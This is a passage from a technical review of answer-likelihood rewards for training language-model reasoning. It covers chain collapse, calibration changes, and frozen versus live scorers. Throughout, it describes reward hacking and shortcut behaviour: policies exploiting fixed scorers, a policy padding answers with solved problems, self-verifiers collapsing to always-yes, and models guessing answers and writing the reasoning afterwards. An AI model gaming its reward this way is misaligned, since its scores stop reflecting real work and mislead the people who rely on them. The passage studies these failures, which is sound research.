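Probability and log rewards differ more when the policy has a weak hunch. On average, a probability reward is highest when all the probability is on the likeliest option, so it encourages the policy to commit even if the hunch is right only 40% of the time. A log reward is highest on average when the scorer's probabilities match the true chances. When the answer is one option letter, the mean token probability that Yu and colleagues use as a reward equals the answer probability, so it also encourages committing to a hunch and neither encourages nor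 discourages blind guessing.

The log reward can also favour saying nothing useful over committing to a reasoned conclusion. A chain that reasons to a confident answer and is right 70% of the time earns about −1.40 on average, no more than a chain that leaves all four options at 25%. Below that success rate, the confident chain earns less.

This may help to explain a result from Kwiatkowski and colleagues. Log-probability rewards shortened the chains early in training in all their settings, although the chains recovered their length on mathematics problems with short answers. On those problems, neither an outcome reward nor a probability reward caused this early shortening. Kwiatkowski and colleagues did not test this explanation, and chains can shrink for other reasons.

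Group normalisation keeps the average penalty for guessing but still favours a lucky guess. Suppose four of eight chains hedge, and the other four each commit to a different option. With a log reward, the hedging chains each get a normalised reward of +0.60, the correct guess gets +1.37, and the wrong guesses get −1.25 each. Over many questions, the policy should learn to guess less, but on any one question it becomes more likely to repeat the guess that was right.

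These calculations assume that wrong guesses lose reward. A method that drops negative gains removes that cost, even if it uses a logarithm.

### Chains written towards a known answer

Four studies document shortcuts like these in detail, but none trained a model on an answer-likelihood step reward. They show that models write such text, and one also shows what happens to a model that learns from it. Any claim about how a likelihood reward would treat the same text is an inference.

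Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, studied reasoning that works backwards from the answer. They had Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, write chains of thought for the same 935 mathematics problems under two prompts. One prompt contained only the problem, while the other also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only chains with correct final answers and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.

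The *answer-first rate* is the share of chains that state the correct answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. It was 47.4% when the model had seen the answer and 26.6% when it had not. A chain that states the answer early may still have derived it. The median chain written without the answer ran to 24,700 characters, so its first 20% has room for a short derivation, leaving the rest for checking. The gap is wider within the first 1,000 characters, where 42.0% of the chains written with the answer stated it, compared with 12.2% of the others.

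The copy that learned from chains written without the answer scored 95.1% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, almost the same as the original model's 95.2%. The other copy scored 78.9%, and the loss was larger on harder problems. Every training chain ended in the correct answer, so checking final answers could not have caught the flaw. Cutting the longer chains to the length of the shorter ones did not reproduce the loss.

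Lee and colleagues then traced most of the damage to early statements of the answer. They split the chains written with the answer by whether the answer appeared in the first 20% of the chain. A model trained on the 438 chains where it did scored 64.2%, and a model trained on the other 497 scored 86.2%. When they took the 438 chains, deleted the line where the answer first appeared (about 1.4% of a typical chain), and trained on them again, the score rose to 88.8%.

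The instruction mattered more than whether the prompt included the answer. When the prompt gave the answer but told the model to derive it first and reveal it only at the end, the loss on MATH-500 shrank from 16.2 to 4.3 points.

The model that learned from these chains also tended to state its own final answer early when it solved new problems without an answer in the prompt. It did so in 48.7% of its chains, compared with 36.5% for the other copy. A step reward might teach the same habit, because it would give most of the credit to the line whose removal restored most of the accuracy.

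The comparison is limited because all the early answers in this training data were correct, whereas a policy that guesses during reinforcement learning is often wrong and may lose reward for it. Lee and colleagues also found no loss on two multiple-choice benchmarks, but they had trained on mathematics chains, so this does not show that training a policy on guessed multiple-choice answers would be harmless.

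Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, measured how the answer's likelihood changes over chains that rely on a shortcut. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with an outcome reward, and hid the correct answer in each prompt as the question's index number. They classed a chain as a shortcut if its answer was right with the hidden number and wrong without it. The reference answer's likelihood tended to be high early in shortcut chains and to rise more gradually in genuine ones. A random shortcut chain had a higher average likelihood over its length than a random genuine chain in 94.7% of comparisons.

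In another run, the answer-checking program also accepted any number divisible by 5. The same comparison then identified the shortcut chain only 10.0% of the time, because the model had learned to give wrong answers that the program accepted. An answer-likelihood reward would not reinforce those answers, but it would favour shortcuts that end at the reference answer.

### Miracle steps

Mang and colleagues also examined solutions in which their model reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning. With help from four annotators, they sorted 131 flaws into six types. Twenty-one were *miracle steps*, where the solution contains invalid or disconnected steps and then suddenly produces the correct result. In one example, a solution gets *x* = −827 from a wrong equation and gives the correct value, *x* = 73, on the next line. Other flaws included declaring a general rule after testing a few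 cases, and assuming without proof that a triangle is equilateral.

The model could most often give the correct answer without reasoning on the problems with miracle steps. The correct answer was among its 64 direct candidates for 83% of these problems, compared with 63% for problems with other types of flaw. Mang and colleagues consider memorisation from pretraining a likely cause, since the competition problems were too hard for the model to solve easily and had many possible answers. They stress that the link between miracle steps and answering without reasoning is only a correlation.

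An outcome reward would credit every step of such a solution equally, but in the last row of the first table, a step reward would give 2.77 nats to the unsupported step and nothing to the others. Crediting steps separately helps if the step with the largest gain contains the key idea, but if that step is a recalled answer, the policy learns most from the worst part of the solution.

Mang and colleagues showed that the training signal can change how often miracle steps occur. They replaced the outcome reward with a model that grades the whole solution against a list of criteria for that problem. In their evaluation, the number of miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted the steps, and it had also written the criteria and the scores used to train the grader. When its judgements were compared with those of humans, Gemini did not favour either trained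 model's solutions.

### Guess-and-verify solutions

Models can also guess an answer and then check that it fits. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for this and similar shortcuts in 3,528 solutions from eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The mathematics, physics and chemistry problems came from olympiad-level sources and Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Three language models voted on whether a shortcut had replaced a step that the problem was meant to test, and no model judged its own solutions.

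Flagged solutions made up 28.3% of those to olympiad-level problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, but only 2.2% of those to a separate set of easy textbook problems. Flagged solutions produced 44.1% of GPT-4.1's correct answers, the highest share of any model, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest share, at 8.2%.

These percentages are rough. Experts with doctorates in the relevant fields labelled 300 solutions, and the voting models agreed with them about 75% of the time. The models missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions the experts considered clean. Ren and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds.

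In one chemistry problem, the model must identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalls thallium sulfate, confirms that it fits, and stops without calculating the figures for the carbonate (87%) and the nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out. Answer guessing of this kind accounted for 60% of the flagged solutions in chemistry and 25% in mathematics. Enumeration, which includes stopping at the first candidate that fits, accounted for 7% in mathematics.

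Under a step reward, the step that names thallium sulfate would get most of the gain. If that step raised the answer's probability to 0.80, calculating the figures for the other two salts could add at most 0.22 nats, even though those calculations are needed to justify the answer.

The answer's format also seems to matter. The flagged share was 42% on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam but only 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than formulas, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, short answers, which are the most convenient for likelihood scoring, are also the easiest to guess.

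They also told three of the models not to use shortcuts and to abstain when they could not derive the answer. With the strictest instruction, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and unflagged fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts, which the models mostly replaced with abstentions.

Ren and colleagues conjecture that outcome rewards encourage guess-and-verify, because a guess has some chance of success and giving up has none. The audit involved no training, so it cannot test this conjecture. It shows that even without a likelihood reward, capable models write a candidate answer first and check it afterwards, so a step reward could reinforce a pattern that is already common.

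### Exploits observed under likelihood rewards

Few published cases show a policy learning a text exploit from an answer-likelihood reward. BOW, a next-word-prediction method with a frozen scorer, had to deal with reasoning that just names the answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues observed chains getting shorter, which is a loss of reasoning but does not show that the remaining text hints at the answer.

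Other methods have safeguards against exploits, such as the record-score rule of Wang, Wang and colleagues and the step counting in *OPERA*. A safeguard shows that the developers considered an exploit possible, but it is weak evidence of how often the exploit would occur without it.

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) uses a rise in answer likelihood as a warning sign. It trains a model to rewrite questions so that another model can solve them more easily. A judge model measures how predictable the correct answer is before and after the rewrite, and the rewriting model loses reward if the answer has become much more predictable, because the rewrite may have given it away. A step reward based on answer likelihood would increase with the same change. The difference is reasonable, since a rewritten question should not contain the solution, while a reasoning step should move toward it, but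 a rise in likelihood alone cannot distinguish progress from a leaked answer.

The exploits may not be rare, even though few cases have been observed. Test accuracy is a poor indicator of when a chain first states its answer, because a policy that guesses early and reasons afterwards may still score well. The answer-first rate would take little compute to measure before and after training with a likelihood reward, and an increase would be a reason to read the chains.

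## Does training change the scorer instead of the reasoning?

Text exploits raise the answer likelihood by changing what the policy writes. Under self-scoring, the likelihood can also rise because the policy has learned to give the reference answer more probability after any text, or after no reasoning at all. Yu and colleagues justify likelihood rewards by claiming that this probability directly indicates how good the model judges its reasoning to be. If that is right, a model whose scores rise during training should also be reasoning better. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tracked accuracy, answer likelihood and chain length side by side, so their results can be used to check this.

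### How the Meta study compared rewards

They trained two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on four datasets. MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000, contain mathematics problems with short answers. NuminaProof and Alpaca have about 50,000 examples each and mostly long answers. NuminaProof pairs theorems with written proofs, and Alpaca pairs general instructions with open-ended responses.

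They compared six rewards.

| Reward | What a chain earns |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 100 for an answer that exactly matches the reference, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format, 0 otherwise |
| Probability | The probability of the whole reference answer, as in VeriFree |
| Average probability | The mean probability of its tokens, as in RLPR |
| Log-probability | The logarithm of the probability of the whole answer |
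| Average log-probability | The same logarithm divided by the number of tokens |
| JEPO | The logarithm of the mean answer probability across the group's chains |

In every likelihood run, the current policy was the scorer, and the update included both the chain term and the answer term. In a separate comparison, each model was fine-tuned to give the reference answer straight after the question. This supervised baseline shows how far answer likelihood can rise without reasoning.

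They measured accuracy in two ways. *Greedy* accuracy takes the most probable token at each point of the answer, while *sampled* accuracy draws tokens at random from the model's probabilities. They also reported the log-likelihood per token of the reference answer on held-out questions, and its *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the negative of that log-likelihood. A perplexity of 1 means the model gives every token of the reference answer a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 4 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

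The main short-answer results use 32 chains per question and average two training runs. The long-answer results use four chains per question and include no measure of spread, so small differences among them mean little.

### Chain collapse on long answers

On proofs, most of the likelihood rewards nearly eliminated the reasoning.

| Training on NuminaProof | Llama: log-likelihood per token | Llama: chain length in tokens | Qwen: log-likelihood per token | Qwen: chain length in tokens |
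|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2871 | 474.0 | −1.1838 | 225.6 |
| Log-probability | −1.1124 | 9.1 | −1.0174 | 5.3 |
| Average probability | −1.1157 | 9.1 | −1.0217 | 10.0 |
| JEPO | −1.1104 | 34.1 | −1.0218 | 14.1 |
| Probability | −1.2859 | 469.6 | −1.1862 | 225.2 |
| Supervised, no reasoning | −1.1127 | 5.0 | −1.0172 | 5.0 |

The lengths include formatting tokens. The supervised models have no chain but still have a length of 5 tokens, so a length of 9.1 leaves about four tokens of text.

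Training Llama with the log-probability reward raised the answer's log-likelihood by 0.1747 nats per token, and supervised training without reasoning raised it by 0.1744. The policy had become better at predicting the text of a proof from the theorem, and someone watching only the reward could not have told this apart from better reasoning.

The probability reward left the chains long and taught the models almost nothing. A proof has so many tokens that the product of their probabilities is practically zero. At the untrained Llama's average of −1.2871 nats per token, a 300-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁸. Every chain's reward is then practically zero, so subtracting the average reward of the other chains leaves nothing to learn from. Averaging the token probabilities avoids this problem, because one improbable token no longer brings the whole reward close to zero. The models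 did learn from that reward, but their chains collapsed too.

The results were less clear for open-ended answers. With the log-probability reward on Alpaca, Llama's chains shrank from 134.2 to 14.2 tokens and its log-likelihood ended at −0.9397, compared with −0.9381 for supervised training. But the probability reward also shortened the chains here, to 58.6 tokens for Llama and from 83.7 to 16.6 for Qwen, so a reward based on the raw probability does not guarantee long chains. It did not teach Llama the answers either, since the model's log-likelihood fell from −1.3493 to −1.5772.

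### Why the chains shrank

Kwiatkowski and colleagues suspected that shorter chains earned higher scores even before training. To check, they had the untrained Llama write 1,000 chains for each of 100 random problems and correlated chain length with the log-probability of the reference answer.

On NuminaProof, the correlation between chain length and answer log-probability was slightly positive across all chains, but the average correlation within a problem was clearly negative. This can happen if some theorems have both longer chains and more predictable proofs. Only the within-problem correlation affects training, since the baseline compares a chain with others for the same question. On MATH, the log-probability correlation was negative both across all chains and within problems. With raw probability, the average within-problem correlation on MATH was slightly positive, and the probability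 reward did not shorten the chains.

This correlation was present before any training, so a frozen copy of the initial model would have given the same first push towards short chains. The collapse can therefore start without any change in the scorer, though a changing scorer may then reinforce it. Once the chains are short, the answer term trains the policy to write proofs directly after a few tokens, which should raise the scores of short chains further. This second stage is an inference from the gradient, and the study did not test it separately.

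Two interventions kept the chains long. One was a stronger penalty on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the initial model. The other deducted reward for every token missing below a minimum length:

$$R_l(z) = r \cdot \min\{|z| - l_0,\, 0\}$$

Here |*z*| is the length of the chain, $l_0$ is the minimum length (100, 150, 300 or 500 tokens in the experiments) and *r* is the penalty per missing token. To cancel the gain from shortening, *r* is set to the rise in reward over the first 40 training steps of the original run, divided by the fall in chain length. If the reward rose by 10 nats while the chains lost 400 tokens, *r* would be 0.025. With a minimum of 100, a 20-token chain would lose 2 nats and a 100-token chain would lose nothing.

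Both interventions worked as intended, but the answer's log-likelihood got worse as the penalty or the minimum increased. The penalty rewards length regardless of content, so it can preserve text without making it useful. The warm-started model, which had practised giving proofs after chains, also kept some of its reasoning but only matched supervised training.

They offer two possible reasons why reasoning did not help on long answers. One is that long chains take longer to train, because the reward has to be credited to more tokens. But they point out that this would not explain why the log-probability reward shortened chains on MATH when the probability reward did not, and that if it were the cause, the length penalty should have helped. The other is that a model can do some reasoning in its internal layers while it writes a long answer, but a short answer leaves no room for that. They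 suggest testing this with datasets whose answers range from short to long.

By contrast, Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on proofs, and JEPO reached a better held-out likelihood than supervised fine-tuning after the same number of passes through the data. Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute the difference to training that was about ten times longer, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. The models were also larger. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' own JEPO run, Llama kept 34 tokens in its chain and beat supervised training by 0.0023 nats per token, which is too little to count as support. Chains may become useful on proofs with much more compute, and the collapse may be specific to small models and short runs.

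Rewarding individual steps would create the same initial pressure to drop the reasoning. Because the untrained model found the correct proof more probable without its own reasoning, a typical chain would have a negative total gain, while an empty chain would get exactly zero. A rule that never gives a negative reward would remove this pressure, but it would also give nearly every chain the same reward. The published step-reward methods mostly use short answers and add an outcome reward, so their reasoning is less likely to collapse completely. But Li and colleagues use the same on-policy gains to distribute a length penalty over the steps, so the policy will learn to drop a useful step if the scorer undervalues it.

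### Similar accuracy, different probabilities

On short answers, where the chains recovered their length, the reasoning clearly mattered. These are the results for Llama on MATH.

| Training on MATH | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity | Chain length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.29 | 327 |
| Outcome | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.87 | 321 |
| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.14 | 314 |
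| Average probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 2.95 | 320 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.21 | 299 |
| Supervised, no reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.63 | 5 |

All the models trained to reason have about the same greedy accuracy, roughly three times that of the supervised model. So the model trained with the log-probability reward learned more than how to recite answers. Some of its gain over the untrained model may come from learning the dataset's answer format, since both the training reward and the test required an exact match.

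The supervised model gets 14.4% of the problems right and has a perplexity of 2.63, while the model trained with an outcome reward gets 42.7% right and has a perplexity of 13.87. Judged by answer likelihood, the supervised model is far better, even though it solves only about a third as many problems.

The log-probability and outcome rewards lead to almost the same greedy accuracy, but the answer log-likelihood is −0.79 nats per token with the log-probability reward and −2.63 with the outcome reward, a difference of 1.84. The log-likelihood rose by 3.42 nats in total during the log-probability run, so more than half of that rise was not needed to reach similar greedy accuracy and must come from something other than choosing better answers.

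The pattern held for the other three pairs of model and dataset. Across all four pairs, the log-probability reward lowered sampled accuracy by 7 to 13 points compared with an outcome reward, while greedy accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +3.9 points. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, greedy accuracy was 38.3% with the outcome reward, 37.9% with the log-probability reward and 38.1% with its length-averaged version. This is a slight exception to Kwiatkowski and colleagues' statement that all the likelihood rewards beat the outcome reward on greedy accuracy with groups of 32. The outcome figure has a spread of 2.4 points, so none of the three is clearly ahead.

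### A change in calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, answers it gives a probability of 0.75 should be correct 75% of the time. Calibration can improve without any change in the answers. Suppose two models face the same 100 questions, each with a one-token answer. They prefer the same answer to every question and are right on 40. The first model puts nearly all its probability on its preferred answer, while the second spreads some over the alternatives.

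| | Sharp model | Spread model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the preferred answer | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Probability of the reference answer when the preferred answer is wrong | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Greedy accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Sampled accuracy | 39% | 33% |
| Average log-likelihood | −4.15 | −1.91 |
| Perplexity | 63.6 | 6.8 |

The spread model's average log-probability reward is 2.24 nats higher than the sharp model's. The gain comes entirely from the 60 questions that both models get wrong, where the reference answer's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.05. On the 40 questions that both get right, the reward falls slightly. Sampled accuracy also falls, because the spread model sometimes draws an alternative when its first choice is correct.

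The direction of each change matches the difference between the outcome and log-probability rewards in the MATH results. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain it the same way. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 0 to 0.01 barely changes a raw-probability reward but greatly changes a log-probability reward. They presume that the log-probability reward smooths the model's predictions and that outcome and probability rewards sharpen them. They did not compare stated probabilities with actual success rates, so the change in calibration is inferred from perplexity and the gap between greedy and sampled accuracy.

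Outcome rewards can also make the probabilities worse. Qwen's perplexity on DeepScaleR rose from 13.12 to 34.85 during training, although its greedy accuracy rose from 14.0% to 38.3%. Tang and colleagues' outcome reward did not improve the likelihood of held-out answers, and they also suggest that such training changes calibration.

The log-probability reward also made the answer's likelihood depend less on which chain the policy wrote. Kwiatkowski and colleagues estimated that likelihood from one chain and again by averaging the answer's probability over 32 chains. Averaging gives a higher estimate if some chains support the answer much better than others. For Llama on MATH, averaging raised the estimate from −1.97 to −1.32 after training with the probability reward, but only from −0.79 to −0.68 after training with the log-probability reward. The policy could have become more consistent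 in its reasoning, or it could have learned to keep some probability on the correct answer even after a bad chain, as in the memorisation example.

Better calibration is useful when people rely on a model's probabilities, but it makes the reward a less reliable measure of reasoning. The average reward can rise because the policy has become less confident in its mistakes, even if its reasoning hasn't improved. Tang and colleagues observed a mild version of this problem when they varied the number of chains in JEPO. In one run, accuracy on the training questions fell slightly during training, which they compared to over-optimising an imperfect reward.

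### The missing control

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran no experiments, in the main paper or its appendices, with a frozen, lagged or separate scorer. They also did not test scoring with the current policy while detaching the score. Their experiments therefore cannot show how much of any result comes from self-scoring.

The supervised baseline shows that, on proofs, training without reasoning can produce the whole rise in likelihood, but it does not show whether a reward from a frozen scorer would have preserved the reasoning. Short chains already scored higher before training, so a frozen scorer could have led to the same collapse. On MATH, the log-probability reward differs from the outcome reward in two ways. It uses a likelihood instead of a checked answer, and it alone trains the model on the reference answer after every chain. Either difference could account for the change in calibration.

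The results limit how a reward curve should be interpreted. *GeneralThinker* treats a higher log-likelihood as a sign that the reasoning is more compatible with the correct answer. This is reasonable when the same weights score two chains for the same question, subject to the exploits already described. Comparing scores from the start and end of training also requires rescoring saved chains, to separate changes in the scorer from changes in the reasoning.

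### Rewards with no reference answer

A related family of methods uses no reference answers and rewards a model for its own confidence. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analysed these methods in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* and concluded that they all reinforce outputs to which the model already assigns high probability.

Their main case is *majority voting*. The policy answers the same question several times, and each response earns 1 if it agrees with the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. They assume the usual training objective, which maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from a starting policy. For a fixed reward, this objective has a known solution:

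$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of a response and *r* is its reward. A response that earns 1 has its odds multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to one that earns 0.

Suppose the policy answers 68 on 60% of its attempts and 72 on the other 40%, and the correct answer is 72. With β = 1, if every round reached its optimum, each would multiply the odds of 68 by 2.72, and the share of 68 would go from 60% to 80%, 92% and 97% over three rounds. An outcome reward based on the correct answer would apply the same multiplier to the odds of 72, moving its share from 40% to 64%, 83% and 93%.

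Real training takes one partial step per round. The convergence proof by He and colleagues assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises its share. They checked both assumptions in experiments. The second assumption already contains much of the conclusion, so their training runs are stronger evidence than the theorem.

In one experiment, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Training with majority-vote rewards initially matched training with correct answers on three competition benchmarks. Later, the reward kept rising while benchmark accuracy fell and the reward agreed less and less with the true answers. Tuning delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and in the most stable configuration it began after about 1,000 steps. Runs with only 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, but those with 512 or more did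 not.

In another experiment, the model trained on 25 problems, one at a time, with its average log-probability for its own output as the reward. Training changed whether the greedy answer was correct for only three of them. For the other 22, it made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong.

Rewarding the probability of the policy's whole output also shortened its responses, but for a different reason than in the collapse on proofs. A product of token probabilities shrinks with every token, so a short output automatically scores higher. In the Meta study, the product covers only the reference answer, whose length does not depend on the chain. The chains shrank there because the answer was more probable after a shorter chain.

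### What the reference answer changes

With a reference answer, the policy no longer chooses the target. In the example above, an answer-likelihood reward would favour chains that lead to 72, even though the policy prefers 68. The rise and fall that He and colleagues observed depends on a reward that can favour a wrong answer, which the likelihood of the correct answer cannot do. They put methods that predict real text, such as *RLP*, in a separate class because the text provides ground truth from outside the model.

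The drawback is that only the dataset's wording of an answer counts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable rewards, describes VeriFree as replacing the false positives of a model that judges answers with the false negatives of exact matching.

Even with a reference answer, the scores still come from the policy's own probabilities. Putting the log-likelihood into the formula above as the reward for a chain gives

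$$\pi^*(z) \propto \pi_0(z)\, p(a \mid x, z)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, this is Bayes' rule, and it gives the distribution of chains the starting policy writes when it goes on to produce the reference answer. This training selects among chains the policy can already write, according to how strongly each one leads the scorer to the answer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that a reference answer can shape the chain even when no verifier evaluates the chain.

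The formula holds only while the scorer stays fixed. In the earlier example, the policy starts out writing the sound chain and the filler equally often, and the scorer gives the answer a probability of 0.8 after the sound chain and 0.2 after the filler. With β = 1, the optimum is to write the sound chain 80% of the time. If the scorer has partly memorised the answer and gives it 0.5 after the filler, the optimum drops to 62%. If the scorer gives 0.8 after both, the optimum is 50%, the same as at the start.

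## Does scoring with an older copy of the model help?

If the scorer in that example never changed, the optimum would stay at 80% sound chains throughout training. The easiest way to keep the scorer constant is to save a copy of the policy before training and use it for every score. A lagged scorer is a compromise because it still follows the policy, but with a delay.

No published experiment appears to compare live copies (the current policy scoring itself) with lagged and frozen ones under an answer-likelihood reward. The evidence comes from related methods that use a confidence score, a checklist or imitation of a teacher as the reward, and from one ablation that reported chain length but not accuracy.

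### What freezing removes and what it leaves

A frozen copy gives the same text the same score throughout training. In the memorisation example, the policy may learn to answer correctly after the filler, but the frozen copy still gives the answer a probability of 0.2 there, so the sound chain keeps its lead of 1.39 nats. Because training never updates the copy, the score adds no answer term to the gradient. The average score on a fixed set of questions is also easier to interpret, because it can rise only if the policy has changed what it writes.

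The new text may still be worse reasoning. An opening guess such as "The answer is probably 72" also raises the answer's likelihood under a frozen copy, because that copy tends to repeat what is in its context too. The frozen copy has the same pretraining as the policy, so it may also have memorized the answers that the policy recalls in miracle steps.

A frozen copy also keeps the initial model's quirks, such as the untrained Llama's preference for short chains before proofs, whereas a live scorer could in principle learn to use longer ones. One remedy would be to train the copy to give answers after chains and then freeze it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues did this training before one of their runs, but they did not try freezing the trained copy.

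### Reasoning that the frozen copy cannot use

A frozen copy of the initial model estimates how often that model would give the reference answer after a chain of reasoning. This estimate becomes less relevant as the policy learns, for example if the policy develops a compact notation that the initial model rarely used.

| Chain | Answer probability, current policy | Answer probability, frozen copy | Log score, current policy | Log score, frozen copy |
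|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional notation | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Compact notation | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.11 | −1.20 |

The policy succeeds more often after the compact chain than after the conventional one, but the frozen copy scores the compact chain 0.98 nats lower. Training on that score would discourage the notation that works better. Someone who wants to read the chains might welcome this pressure, but it limits what the policy can learn.

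Experiments on distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher's token probabilities, show how much an outdated copy can hurt performance. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees the reference solution. The developers compared a repeatedly refreshed teacher with a frozen one, measuring average accuracy on four tasks.

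| Student and method | Refreshed teacher | Frozen teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, basic method | 65.76% | 47.99% |
| 8 billion parameters, extended method | 65.97% | 41.04% |
| 4 billion parameters, basic method | 60.00% | 25.28% |
| 4 billion parameters, extended method | 61.88% | 27.29% |

The frozen runs improved briefly and then got worse, and the models stopped writing too early. A frozen scorer would probably do less damage than a frozen teacher, because a teacher influences every token the student writes, while a scorer only ranks text the policy has already produced.

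### Over-optimising a fixed scorer

A frozen scorer's errors also stay fixed, so with enough training the policy can learn to exploit them. In the next example, the policy starts by writing the sound chain 50% of the time, the filler 49.99% of the time and a strange chain 0.01% of the time. The strange chain raises the frozen copy's answer probability to 0.97, but the policy answers correctly after it only 10% of the time.

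The formula from the previous section, $\pi^*(z) \propto \pi_0(z)\,p(a \mid x, z)^{1/\beta}$, gives the optimal mixture of chains. A smaller β weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so the policy optimises the score harder.

| β | Sound chain | Filler | Strange chain | Average probability from the frozen copy | Policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
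| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.02% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0.93 | 0.27 |

At first, the score and the success rate rise together, but with the weakest penalty, the score reaches 0.93 while the success rate falls to 0.27. A live scorer would give the strange chain only 0.1, so training would not push the policy toward it, at least until an update made the correct answer more likely after it.

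Researchers knew this pattern from learned reward models well before 2025. As a policy trains against a fixed reward model, quality first improves, then declines while the reward keeps rising. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) found a related problem without any training, so scorer drift cannot explain it. A language model wrote essays and revised them using feedback from a language-model judge. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores diverged from human scores. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and it was more likely when the author and the judge had the same dialogue history.

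More recent work has looked for ways to tell when a fixed model's scores become unreliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies *best-of-N* selection, where a policy writes N responses and a frozen reward model picks the one with the highest score. If one response in 1,000 gets an undeserved top score, a set of eight has a 0.8% chance of containing such a response, and a set of 512 has a 40% chance. Reward hacking in the experiments was most severe at N = 512.

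The proposed remedy assumes that the reward model is accurate only for typical responses. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses from the policy. Its prediction error is larger on unusual responses, and the method uses this error to lower their scores. This correction might also work for a frozen likelihood scorer, but it would penalise useful reasoning that the initial policy rarely wrote, such as the compact notation.

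*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) provides the closest comparison of live and frozen scorers during training. Its reward, *self-certainty*, measures a model's confidence in the response and uses no reference answer. One run computed this reward with the fixed base model, and the other with the current policy. Around the 100th update, the policy with the frozen scorer learned to raise its reward by adding an extra, already solved problem to its answer. The run with the live scorer stayed stable and showed no such behaviour.

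This result favours live scoring, but only part of it is likely to carry over to answer-likelihood rewards. Extra text that is easy to predict raises confidence in the whole response, while an answer-likelihood reward covers only the tokens of the reference answer. The extra problem would help only if it made that answer more probable. It is also unclear why the live scorer was safe, since the current policy should be confident about a solved problem too. He and colleagues found that rewards without reference answers can appear to work for hundreds of updates before accuracy falls.

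### Live and frozen checklist verifiers

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, found the opposite problem with a live scorer. They trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions with several requirements. A verifier language model answered yes or no to each item on a checklist, and the reward was based on the share of items it approved. They measured progress with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check.

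| Verifier | Training step | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 73.89% |
| Current policy, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Current policy, with safeguards | 100 | 77.02% |
| Initial policy, unchanged | 200 | 73.83% |
| Separate 20-billion-parameter model | 200 | 82.41% |
| Separate 120-billion-parameter model | 200 | 84.00% |

Without safeguards, the live verifier approved more and more checklist items whether or not the response satisfied them, which Dash and colleagues call *always-yes collapse*. They give two reasons. First, the verifier tends to be overconfident about the kind of response the same model produces. Second, because the verifier shares weights with the model that writes the responses, an update can raise the reward by making the verifier more lenient instead of improving the responses. This second reason is the checklist counterpart of the answer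 term.

Their safeguards train the verifier as well as the policy. The verifier learns from labelled examples and from recent responses that it labels by repeated voting. A checklist item counts as satisfied if at least 75% of the votes are "yes" and as failed if at most 37.5% are, and training skips the items in between. A penalty also reduces the verifier's "yes" votes on responses that failed the checklist as a whole. With only labelled examples and three votes per item, accuracy was 74.77% with a penalty weight of 0.5 and 75.56% with 0.1. Adding the recent responses raised it to 76.27%, and increasing the votes to eight raised it to 77.02%.

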